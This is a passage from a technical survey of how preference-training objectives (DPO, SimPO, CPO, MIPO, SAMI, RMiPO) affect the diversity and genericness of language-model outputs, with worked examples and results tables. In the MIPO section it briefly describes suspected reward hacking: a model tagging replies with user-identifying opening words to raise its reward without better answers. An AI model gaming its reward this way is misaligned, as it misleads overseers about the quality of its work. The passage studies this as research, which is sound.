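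In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the reference model gives one answer nearly all the probability and the preferences hardly matter. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's probability for one response relative to the other was very often close to 0 or 1, which they suggest is probably because the responses differed in length. The reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. A smaller β gives the annotators more influence but may not be enough. If the two sourdough replies have 20 tokens each and the generic one's log-probability under the reference model is 12 nats higher, a 60% preference for the specific reply at β = 0.1 reduces that lead by only 4 nats.

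Xiao and colleagues say that stopping training early reduces this bias without removing it. In the example with shares of 80% and 73%, stopping early would increase the bias, because training starts at the reference model, which is worse than even the biased target. Early stopping helps against a reward that amplifies small differences, but it can't correct a bias that was present from the start.

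Their remedy builds on the entropy bonus described above, which they prove is essentially the only regulariser that makes a model's answers match the preferences exactly. The bonus alone produced unnatural text, so they developed a conditional version. Responses with high enough probability under the reference model receive only the entropy bonus, and all others also get the usual penalty for low probability under that model.

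They measured the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. The table shows the setting with the largest percentage improvement for each model, and a mismatch of zero would be a perfect match:

| Model | Method | Mismatch | Tokens per answer | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | Conditional | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 |
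| OPT-1.3B | Standard | 1.16 | 110 | 6.81 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | Conditional | 0.68 | 229 | 7.08 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by 29% and 41%, but answers became more than twice as long and, despite the entropy bonus, less diverse. The Llama rows use β = 1 and the OPT rows use β = 0.1. With β at 0.1, Llama improved less, from 1.53 to 1.33 at best.

The conditional rule itself can explain the loss of diversity. If three equally good answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the standard objective leaves them unchanged. With a threshold of 30%, the conditional rule treats the first two as equals but still multiplies the third by its reference probability, so the shares become about 48%, 48% and 5%. The rule therefore reduces the pull toward common answers only among those that are already common, and it makes the rare answer less likely.

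### Weighting entropy and the reference model separately

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other rewards responses for being probable under the reference model. The second is a likelihood bonus of the kind that sharpens a model, and it doesn't do so here only because the entropy term has exactly the same weight. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose setting the two weights independently. With η as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on the reference model, their objective is

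maximise E[r(x,y)] + η · entropy(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

and its solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^κ · exp(r(x,y)/η), with κ = β/η

Equal weights give κ = 1, the standard objective. A larger η brings κ below 1, which shrinks every head start. The larger η also weakens the effect of rewards, which Slocum and colleagues consider at least as important. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and 80% of people prefer one of them, standard training at β = 0.1 raises the 4-to-1 odds to the tenth power, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million samples.

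The example in which 60% of annotators prefer the specific reply, and the reference model favours the generic one by four to one, shows how the two weights interact:

| Entropy weight η | Reference weight β | Share of the specific reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 57% |

The first two rows use the standard objective, where a single number controls both effects. A low value exaggerates the majority's preference, and a high one lets the reference model override it. The third row uses Xiao and colleagues' entropy bonus without a reference model. The fourth comes close to the annotators' 60% while still weakly favoring text to which the reference model assigns high probability.

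In the version of this method without reinforcement learning, called Soft Preference Learning, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( η log[π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x)] − β log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

This loss is DPO when η and β are equal and CPO's comparison term when β is zero, so it connects losses with and without a reference model. At the start of training, with η = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the gradient weight for the two 20-token sourdough replies is 0.77 if the specific one won and 0.23 if the generic one did. CPO gave the same weights. Unlike DPO, then, this loss starts with a larger gradient weight when the losing reply is the more probable one.

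For a fixed β, the solution is DPO's ideal policy with a higher temperature applied to whole responses. Ordinary temperature sampling flattens the probabilities at each token separately, so occasional nonsense tokens get into an answer and the model continues from them. When Slocum and colleagues asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor, their DPO model kept writing about a "Dr. Amelia", and raising the token temperature to 1.4 produced more variety but also strings of broken code. Their own model, with η twice β, varied the names and stayed mostly fluent. But changing the temperature of whole responses never changes which of two is more probable, so if DPO would leave the generic reply ahead, this method only narrows its lead.

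To test the trade-off between quality and diversity, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of assistant replies and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. On all nine pairs, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling, and on six it also beat DPO with samplers that exclude improbable tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, but the output was not mostly nonsense even when η was 11 times β.

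On math problems, the benefit depended on difficulty and the number of attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest grade-school problems, with 128 attempts at each, the new method solved 10% more than DPO, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. A modest increase in η also made the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions more accurate than before preference training, whereas DPO made it less accurate.

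These are good results for per-prompt diversity, and the chat experiment covers open-ended questions, which much of this research leaves out. However, all the diversity scores compare answers to the same prompt, so they can't show whether answers to different prompts shared less boilerplate. We also can't assume they did, because lowering κ makes less probable answers more frequent whether they are specific or generic.

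## How much diversity do models lose in post-training, and is the loss blandness?

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on a very large collection of text. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and often further reinforcement learning. Most studies of lost diversity compare only answers to the same prompt. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) also compares answers to different prompts, which should make generic replies easier to see.

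Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned only to imitate human summaries, while another was then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured per-prompt diversity as the average variety within a set of 16. For across-prompt diversity, they took one summary from each set and measured the variety of that collection.

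RLHF greatly reduced the diversity of summaries written for the same prompt, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on whether summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Diversity across prompts also fell in wording and meaning, but much less. Kirk and colleagues interpret this smaller drop as evidence that RLHF pulls a model toward one style regardless of the input.

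The drop has another possible explanation. If we measure variety by entropy, the two kinds of diversity are linked:

H(y) = H(y|x) + I(x;y)

H(y) is the entropy of the response prior, so it measures diversity across prompts. H(y|x) is the average entropy of the answers to one prompt, and I(x;y) is the mutual information between prompts and responses, or average PMI. Generic answers lower I(x;y). The table shows three invented models. Each answers 1,000 prompts and chooses among its possible answers with equal probability.

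| Answers available to the model | Per prompt, H(y∣x) | Across prompts, H(y) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 different ones for each prompt | 2.8 | 9.7 | 6.9 |
| 2 different ones for each prompt | 0.7 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| The same 16 for every prompt | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The model in the second row varies less across prompts than the model in the first, but its answers are just as specific. A model becomes blander when its across-prompt diversity falls by more than its per-prompt diversity, and Kirk and colleagues found that per-prompt diversity fell by more. Their scores are not entropies, so we can't subtract one from the other, but we see no sign in them that the summaries became more generic.

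Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the imitation-trained model. Those summaries were at least about as varied across prompts as unselected ones, which suggests that the reward model's scoring alone did not cause the drop in diversity. A larger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to its starting point, reduced per-prompt diversity further. In early tests on general instructions, which are closer to ordinary chat, they saw no meaningful differences in diversity, but they suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

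### Which stage costs the most?

Early sceptics objected that RLHF reduces diversity no more than other kinds of fine-tuning. Kirk and colleagues' diversity results can't settle this, because the comparison is between RLHF and supervised fine-tuning and leaves out the base model.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks diversity from the base model onward in 13 versions of Olmo 3, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. The 15 test tasks included summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. The Think models reason at length before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models skip supervised fine-tuning and preference training and go straight to reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in semantic diversity, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. The researchers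 measured semantic diversity by comparing the embeddings of 16 answers to the same prompt.

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the usual pipelines, supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity the most. The Think models were trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, while the Instruct models' examples came from a wider range of sources. The researchers conclude that narrow data causes a larger loss. However, developers built the first Instruct model by training the fine-tuned Think model further, so the wider data seems to have restored some of the diversity that the narrow data had removed.

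DPO had a small effect on the Think models partly because they had little diversity left. But it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third for the Instruct models. The Instruct models' preference data also added multi-turn conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

The average for DPO conceals large differences between tasks. These figures for the Instruct models, calculated from the paper's detailed results, use the same scale:

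| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from chatbot users | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| Stories | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| Contested values | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| General instructions | −47 | −16 | −2 |
| News summaries | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Predicting a program's output | −9 | −63 | −3 |

On the four open-ended tasks, where blandness would matter most, DPO reduced diversity by 2 to 16 points and supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 47 to 65. Most of the diversity lost to DPO was on tasks that leave less room for different answers.

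The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity even though they were trained without a KL penalty, so removing the pull toward a reference model doesn't by itself make answers uniform. They also improved much less than the final Think model, reaching 50% to 61% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 93% for Think.

Semantic diversity fell, but variety of wording held steady or rose. For stories, the Think models' semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while their score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If the models had filled their stories with the same stock sentences, the wording score should have fallen too. Base models often repeat themselves, which may have lowered the starting score and so explain part of the rise.

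The researchers also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. The final model's semantic diversity then doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit summaries and rose from 0.09 to 0.22 on news summaries. These results do not fully support the researchers' claim that no task regained diversity. However, the news summaries also became much worse, so their extra variety may have come from errors.

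### Does less variety mean less information?

A model that stops making mistakes loses variety, because wrong answers tend to differ from right ones and from each other. To separate this effect from real narrowing, the Olmo 3 researchers measured diversity among correct answers only. Of the total fall in diversity, 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Correct programs had still become more alike in structure, even where their embeddings suggested little change.

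Open-ended questions have no answer key, so the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini to compare stories. The final Think and Instruct models both lost 63% of the base model's semantic diversity for stories, but it preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the diversity and won only about half of their comparisons.

Stories can therefore be better even when they are less varied, but that doesn't prove these stories were more specific. Base models are easy to beat because they have little training in following requests, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that automated judges tend to favor vague answers.

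Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted only the variety among usable outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but not what the program should do with it. They considered a program usable if it ran without errors and returned something on every test, and two programs different if they gave different results.

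Shypula and colleagues found that models with preference training or reinforcement learning repeated themselves more among valid programs than models with only supervised fine-tuning. But they wrote so many more valid programs that their overall score for different valid programs was still higher. For DPO alone, this overall gain was not statistically significant. To see how both can happen, suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid and 7 of those are different. After training, 24 of 32 are valid and 15 of those are different. The share of valid programs that are different falls from 88% to 63%, but the user gets 15 different working programs instead of 7.

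The same models also scored higher on 100 creative-writing prompts, but this result depends more on the choice of formula. The score for each pair of stories is the product of their two quality ratings and the difference between them, all as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. If average quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, stories can become 60% less different without lowering the score. Without the adjustment for quality, the preference-trained models' stories were clearly more alike.

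Both tests measure variety among good outputs for a single prompt, so they don't rule out generic outputs. For example, a program that returned its input unchanged would be valid for almost every task.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They sampled 50 answers per request and measured the similarity of their embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

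Random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those answers were about unrelated subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence of convergence. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method used to identify the ideas, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Some convergence remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

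Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". But the answers were concentrated mostly in one cluster: of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried on newer models, so it may not be typical. The river is an ancient human metaphor, and nobody knows how often people today would choose it. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

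Neither study compares base models with their post-trained versions, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the convergence open. The river metaphor is a typical answer to its prompt, not a generic one. Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison across prompts is more relevant to blandness. When one model answered two different prompts, the typical similarity between its answers was 0.111, almost the same as the 0.109 for two different models answering different prompts. Models that reused the same few replies would have scored far higher. But embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so they could miss a stock opening in a long answer.

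### The same names in story after story

Character names are the clearest case of convergence across prompts. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages, most of them based on a set of five pictures or words. Without special instructions, a model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters on average. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in every language. In French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of babies in the French records.

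A name that suits almost any story is generic in the sense used here, even if the story itself is quite specific. The hypothesis also requires these names to have been common before training, and it is not obvious that they were. Apart from Leo in French, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most popular in the corresponding birth or population records. The names may still have been common in the fiction the models learned from. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one pattern, stories featuring Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Those training examples explain the Elias pattern more directly than the loss function does.

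Forbidding a model's 20 most-used names cut the top name's share to 8%, but other names, such as Hemlock, took their place. In English stories, the share of characters whose names appear in US records also fell, from 52% to 20%. A fixed list of generic outputs to avoid can lead a model to repeat other outputs and make odder choices.

### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

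In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When they asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A every time. Yet it gave the right proportions when they asked for the whole distribution in a single answer, so the model still had information that its individual answers didn't reflect.

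To find out where this failure arises, they measured how far models' choices were from the requested proportions. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and always choosing A in the example above gives an error of 0.3. For OLMo-2, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, the average error rose at every stage:

| Stage | Error | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
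| DPO | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.442 | 0.031 |

DPO added about as much error as supervised fine-tuning did, and it accounted for a larger share of the added error than of the lost diversity in Olmo 3. Another comparison supports the early sceptics. Mistral-7B's developers describe its instruction-tuned version as fine-tuned without RLHF, yet its error was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the base model. Error rose less for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.19 to 0.34, although its training did include RLHF.

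Further training does not always cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, which received a large amount of additional text and code but no instruction tuning, had a slightly lower error than its base model (0.17 against 0.20). The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54. These errors are failures of per-prompt diversity in an unusual task, and they don't show that answers became generic.

### Can more likelihood training restore diversity?

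Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied, so maximising likelihood does not always make them more uniform. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the rate in the human data it was meant to imitate. A ratio of 2 means the model's answers match twice as often as people's do.

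Fine-tuning on answers to three large opinion surveys brought four small instruction-tuned models within 10% of the human rate on every survey after roughly 3,000 training examples. Three of the models had started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With less data, the result could get worse, as when the model that had started closest to the human rate rose to 2.2 on one survey before it recovered.

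For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of looking for exact matches. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too uniform. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

They also prove a limit on the mismatch. If C is the probability that two answers match, then

|C(model) − C(human)| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

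If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the two rates can differ by at most 0.1. The model's diversity must therefore approach the human level as the model gets closer to the human distribution. This guarantee is useful for multiple-choice surveys but weak for long text. An average error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens. The formula then allows a gap of 1.4, which is no restriction because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

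These results help explain the large losses of diversity during supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3. Training that raises the likelihood of example answers brings the variety of a model's answers closer to that of the examples. If two similar models wrote all the examples, the trained model's answers will be narrow too. Skobelev and colleagues did not train with a preference loss, and they note that the effects of such a loss can persist however much data developers collect. These effects include typicality bias in the labels and the concentrated optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues describe.

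### What share belongs to preference losses?

In Olmo 3, the DPO stage accounts for about 6% of the semantic diversity that the Think models lost overall (4 of 62 percentage points) and about 35% of what the Instruct models lost (23 of 66). In OLMo-2, it accounts for 44% of the increase in sampling error. These shares depend on the order of the stages, since DPO can only reduce the diversity that remains after supervised fine-tuning.

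Even DPO's share of the lost diversity can't be attributed to scoring answers by raw likelihood, because DPO subtracts the reference model's log-likelihood. None of these stage-by-stage comparisons includes SimPO, ORPO or CPO, so they don't estimate how much more or less diversity a model would lose under a reference-free objective. They also measure variety among answers to the same prompt, so they show that variety fell but not that the answers became more generic.

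## Can mutual information replace likelihood as the training signal?

PMI subtracts the response prior, so a stock phrase gets no credit for being common across prompts. Dialogue researchers used it mostly to choose among finished replies, but recent methods bring it into preference training. The most direct of them, Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO), does this through the way it constructs preference pairs. Nam and colleagues build each pair without having a person or judge compare the responses. They sample the starting model's response to a prompt and label it chosen, then sample its response to another, randomly picked prompt and label that rejected. For the sourdough question, the chosen response would be the model's own advice about sourdough, and the rejected one might be its advice about taxes. Ordinary DPO then trains on the pair as if both were answers to the sourdough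 question.

### How answers to the wrong prompt reward PMI

Suppose one of the two sourdough replies came from the sourdough question and is labeled as chosen, while the other came from a random prompt. With the invented probabilities used earlier, the chance that the question produced the specific reply and a random prompt produced the generic one is 0.005 × 0.01, or 5 in 100,000. The chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.00001, or 2 in 10 million. The odds are therefore 250 to 1 that the specific reply is the chosen one. The natural logarithm of 250 is 5.5, which equals the difference between the two replies' PMIs, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts these labels correctly if the reward is PMI.

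Nam and colleagues reach the same result through InfoNCE, a loss that trains a model to pick the matching item out of N candidates. Here one candidate, y⁺, is a response to the right prompt, and the others come from the response prior. The loss is useful because of this inequality:

mutual information ≥ log N + E[ log( exp r(x,y⁺) / Σ exp r(x,yᵢ) ) ]

The sum runs over all N candidates. The last term is the InfoNCE loss with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the bound. The reward that minimises the loss is PMI, plus any amount that is the same for every response to a prompt. With N = 2 the fraction becomes the Bradley-Terry formula, and putting DPO's log-ratio in place of r gives the DPO loss. DPO's log-ratio is not PMI in general, but training on these pairs moves it toward PMI. The ideal policy is

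π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(PMI(x,y)/β)

with PMI computed under the starting model. At β = 1, the generic sourdough reply would go from four times as likely as the specific one to about one sixtieth as likely. Nam and colleagues used β = 0.1, which makes the ideal change far larger, although training in practice stops well short of it.

A short run may even favor the generic reply. If each reply had its own adjustable score, the first step would change that score in proportion to p(y|x) − p(y), because DPO initially weights every pair equally and the reply appears as chosen with probability p(y|x) and as rejected with probability p(y). That difference is 0.01 for the generic reply and about 0.005 for the specific one, so the generic reply's score would rise more at first. The specific reply's score would overtake it later, as the generic reply's score levelled off near its low PMI.

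A practical advantage of MIPO over most uses of PMI is that it doesn't require computing p(y), because responses to random prompts stand in for it. Nam and colleagues tried up to ten rejected responses per chosen one. To avoid generating rejected responses, they tested reshuffling, which reuses the chosen response to one prompt as the rejected response to another.

### Personalisation

Nam and colleagues tested the idea mainly on personalisation, where the model receives a question x and a description c of the user. Their example is a request to explain random variables, which could come from someone with a PhD in mathematics or from a seventh-grader. The chosen response uses the right description. The rejected one uses either another user's description or none, and the reward becomes

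log π_ref(y|x,c) − log π_ref(y|x)

This reward subtracts a response's likelihood for the same question regardless of who asks it, but not its likelihood across questions. A response like "With your background, you can skip the basics" could therefore still score well for a mathematician, even though it would suit their questions about almost anything.

The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models and tested them on three datasets. They compared the models' answers with answers that people had preferred in two of the datasets, and with answers by GPT-4o in the third. A larger model from the same family scored how well each answer fitted the user. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over the three datasets, with ties counted as wins. "Prompting" means that the model before this training also received the user's description. The last three columns use PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning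 algorithm, with a reward from the model in training, from a judge model, or from both.

| Model | Prompting | MIPO | PMI reward | Judge reward | Judge and PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 76.6 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 79.4 | 89.5 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 47.3 | 71.2 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 62.9 | 71.7 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 69.0 | 71.4 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

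MIPO improved the four smaller models by 9 to 24 points. The 7B model gained six wins out of 200 on one dataset, one out of 194 on another and three out of 84 on the third, all from a single training run. The scores in the MIPO column are also slightly inflated, because each one comes from whichever kind of rejected response worked best on that dataset.

A test on Llama-3.3-70B suggests that some benefit remains at larger scale. Four judges from OpenAI and Google compared MIPO's answers with those of the prompted original model. Each judge favored MIPO, in 54% to 62% of comparisons. However, 54% is close to an even split, and the benchmark has only 84 test items.

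These win rates measure personalisation rather than overall quality. The smaller models' judges were told to give 1 point to a general answer and 5 to one that addressed the user's preference. Li and colleagues had likewise told their dialogue judges to prefer specific replies. Nam and colleagues report that their judges agreed with human choices at least 91% of the time, counting ties as agreement. The judges gave the human-preferred answer a higher score in only 63% to 78% of cases.

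### Did the answers become more varied?

Nam and colleagues measured diversity with self-BLEU, which uses BLEU to calculate how much a model's answers overlap with one another. Lower scores mean more variety.

| Model | Before training | After imitating the chosen responses | After MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.379 | 0.389 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.310 | 0.316 | 0.256 |
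| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.312 | 0.316 | 0.272 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.310 | 0.318 | 0.309 |

Reshuffled MIPO trains on exactly the same responses as imitation, which makes the comparison useful. On average, imitation made answers slightly more alike, while MIPO made them less alike. Most of the improvement came from the benchmark that attaches several user descriptions to the same question, and in 4 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, answers became more alike after MIPO. The scores appear to compare answers across each whole test set. If so, they are closer to measuring diversity across prompts than most post-training results are. But self-BLEU counts shared word sequences, so it can't separate stock phrases from shared subject matter.

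A model can also raise PMI by repeating the user's words, which makes the answer easy to trace to that user. In one printed example, a user asks for answers that consider dietary restrictions, cultural tastes and health, then asks why a character in a dialogue chose a salad. The trained Llama 3B model answers under headings such as "Cultural Tastes" and "Health-Related Matters" and suggests that the character may have a cultural preference for salads, which doesn't explain much about the choice. DialoGPT's backward model rewarded the same kind of repetition until the chatbot merely copied messages. MIPO did not go that far, and the same Llama model gave a more helpful answer for a user who likes stories about emotions, suggesting that the character wanted a break from eating alone at a desk.

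### Which rejected responses work best?

The choice of rejected response made a large difference. These are average win rates on the same three datasets:

| Model | Prompting | Reshuffled | Another user's description | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 76.6 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 79.4 | 86.2 | 88.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 47.3 | 54.5 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 62.9 | 66.1 | 70.4 | 71.4 |

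Reshuffled responses were written for a different question and a different user, so a model can distinguish them from the chosen responses by subject alone. A response written without the user description answers the right question and lacks only the personalisation. It is also an exact sample from π_ref(y|x), the term the reward subtracts.

The researchers also tried random strings of letters and digits as rejected responses. On the benchmark with several descriptions per question, win rates with these strings were 4 to 22 points below those with one real rejected response. For three of the four models, the random-string win rates were within a point of those from imitating the chosen responses. This makes sense because a contrast with gibberish doesn't show which real answers are too general. Using ten real rejected responses instead of one raised the win rate for three models and lowered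 it for Llama 3B.

### Why not use the model in training?

In the PMI reward column of the first table, both probabilities come from the model in training:

log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x)

With this reward, average win rates stayed within about two points of prompting for four models and fell 11 points below it for the fifth, Qwen 1.5B. Nam and colleagues suspect reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without improving its answers. Suppose it learns to open every reply to the mathematician with "Certainly" and every reply to the seventh-grader with "Sure". The first word then identifies the user, so mutual information rises although neither user gets a better explanation. This would not raise a reward computed with the frozen starting model, which gives each word about the same probability for both users.

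This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. MIPO and the PMI reward differ in algorithm, data, and which model computes the probabilities. InfoNCE and SAMI, two other losses in the comparison, also compute probabilities with the model being trained, and SAMI did nearly as well as MIPO, so PPO may be part of the cause. For Community Alignment, one of the datasets, the results table lists identical PMI-reward means and standard deviations for both 3B models, so one of those entries is probably a copying error.

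*UpSkill* (2026) uses a similar reward for a different purpose, to make responses to the same prompt differ. It pairs each prompt with one of several numbered "skills" and compares a response's probability under its own skill with its average probability over all skills. The model being trained computes both probabilities.

### SAMI's two-sided loss

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, developed SAMI to make a model follow written principles without preference labels. They call a set of principles a constitution. For each query, the model writes one response under each of two constitutions, and the loss uses the log-likelihood of both responses under both. Suppose one constitution asks for summaries in the style of a pirate and the other for plain summaries. The figures below are invented:

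| Constitution | Pirate summary | Plain summary |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate | −60 | −45 |
| Plain | −80 | −40 |

One half of the loss compares the same response under different constitutions, down each column. It trains the model to make each summary more probable under its own constitution than under the other. This half estimates mutual information the way MIPO's reward does, because it doesn't compare different responses. Both summaries are already more probable under their own constitutions, by 20 and 5 nats.

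The other half compares responses under a fixed constitution, along each row. Under the pirate constitution, the plain summary's log-probability is 15 nats higher only because plain English is more common, so the loss pushes hard to reverse the order. With two responses, this half is the same as CPO's comparison term with β = 1, a reference-free loss on raw likelihood. Fränken and colleagues derive it from mutual information by assuming that all the sampled responses have the same overall probability for the query. That assumption removes the difference that PMI should correct for. In practice the error penalizes common text, as with other reference-free losses, because the gradient weight is largest when the more probable response is the dispreferred one.

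The same asymmetry may contribute to SAMI's length bias, because the loss uses summed log-likelihood without length normalisation. Fränken and colleagues report that SAMI favours long answers much as DPO does, and that including a request for concise responses in the constitution counteracts this.

After three rounds of training, Mistral-7B beat its original version in 66% of comparisons on helpfulness queries and 77% on harmlessness queries, as judged by GPT-4 with a correction for length. It also slightly outperformed the official instruction-tuned version. The successive rounds took only two, four and six gradient steps. Longer training without a restraint could turn the output into gibberish, and a KL penalty did not help in early tests.

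Training for mutual information with a constitution can also make stock phrases more common. When someone asked how to pick a lock, the original model gave instructions, while the SAMI-trained model began "I understand your request, but it's important to note" and recommended a locksmith. That opening would suit a refusal of almost any request, but SAMI rewards it because it is strong evidence that the constitution requires harmless answers. Whether a PMI-based method penalises generic answers depends on which average it subtracts, and SAMI averages over constitutions rather than over prompts.

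In the comparison by Nam and colleagues, SAMI's average win rate was within about one point of MIPO's for four models and five points lower for Qwen 1.5B. MIPO applies more widely because it also works when a prompt has no separate constitution or user description.

### PMI as a margin

Liao and colleagues start from the worry about boilerplate but use PMI more cautiously. Their method, RMiPO, keeps SimPO's length-normalised likelihood as the score and replaces its fixed margin with one that depends on the pair:

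γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, ΔPMI))

ΔPMI is the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected one's, γ_min is 0.3, and γ_max is 1.6. The margin is close to 0.3 when the chosen response has a much higher PMI, and 1.6 when its PMI is equal or lower. Liao and colleagues reason that a pair with a large PMI gap is easy and needs little further training, while an ambiguous or reversed pair needs a strong signal.

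This rule works against the goal of avoiding boilerplate. A larger margin raises the gradient weight, so training pushes harder toward the response the annotator chose. When the winner is generic and the loser specific, ΔPMI is negative and the generic winner gets the maximum margin. The table shows the weights for the first training step, using the 20-token sourdough replies, β = 2 and the PMI gap of 5.5 nats. The last column shows the share of annotators who must prefer the generic reply before training widens its lead.

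| Margin | Weight if the specific reply won | Weight if the generic reply won | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO, fixed at 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 67% |
| RMiPO | 0.82 | 0.60 | 58% |
| RMiPO with the rule reversed | 0.94 | 0.29 | 77% |

RMiPO therefore discourages generic replies less than SimPO does at this setting. Reversing the rule, so that winners with high PMI get the large margin, would discourage them more.

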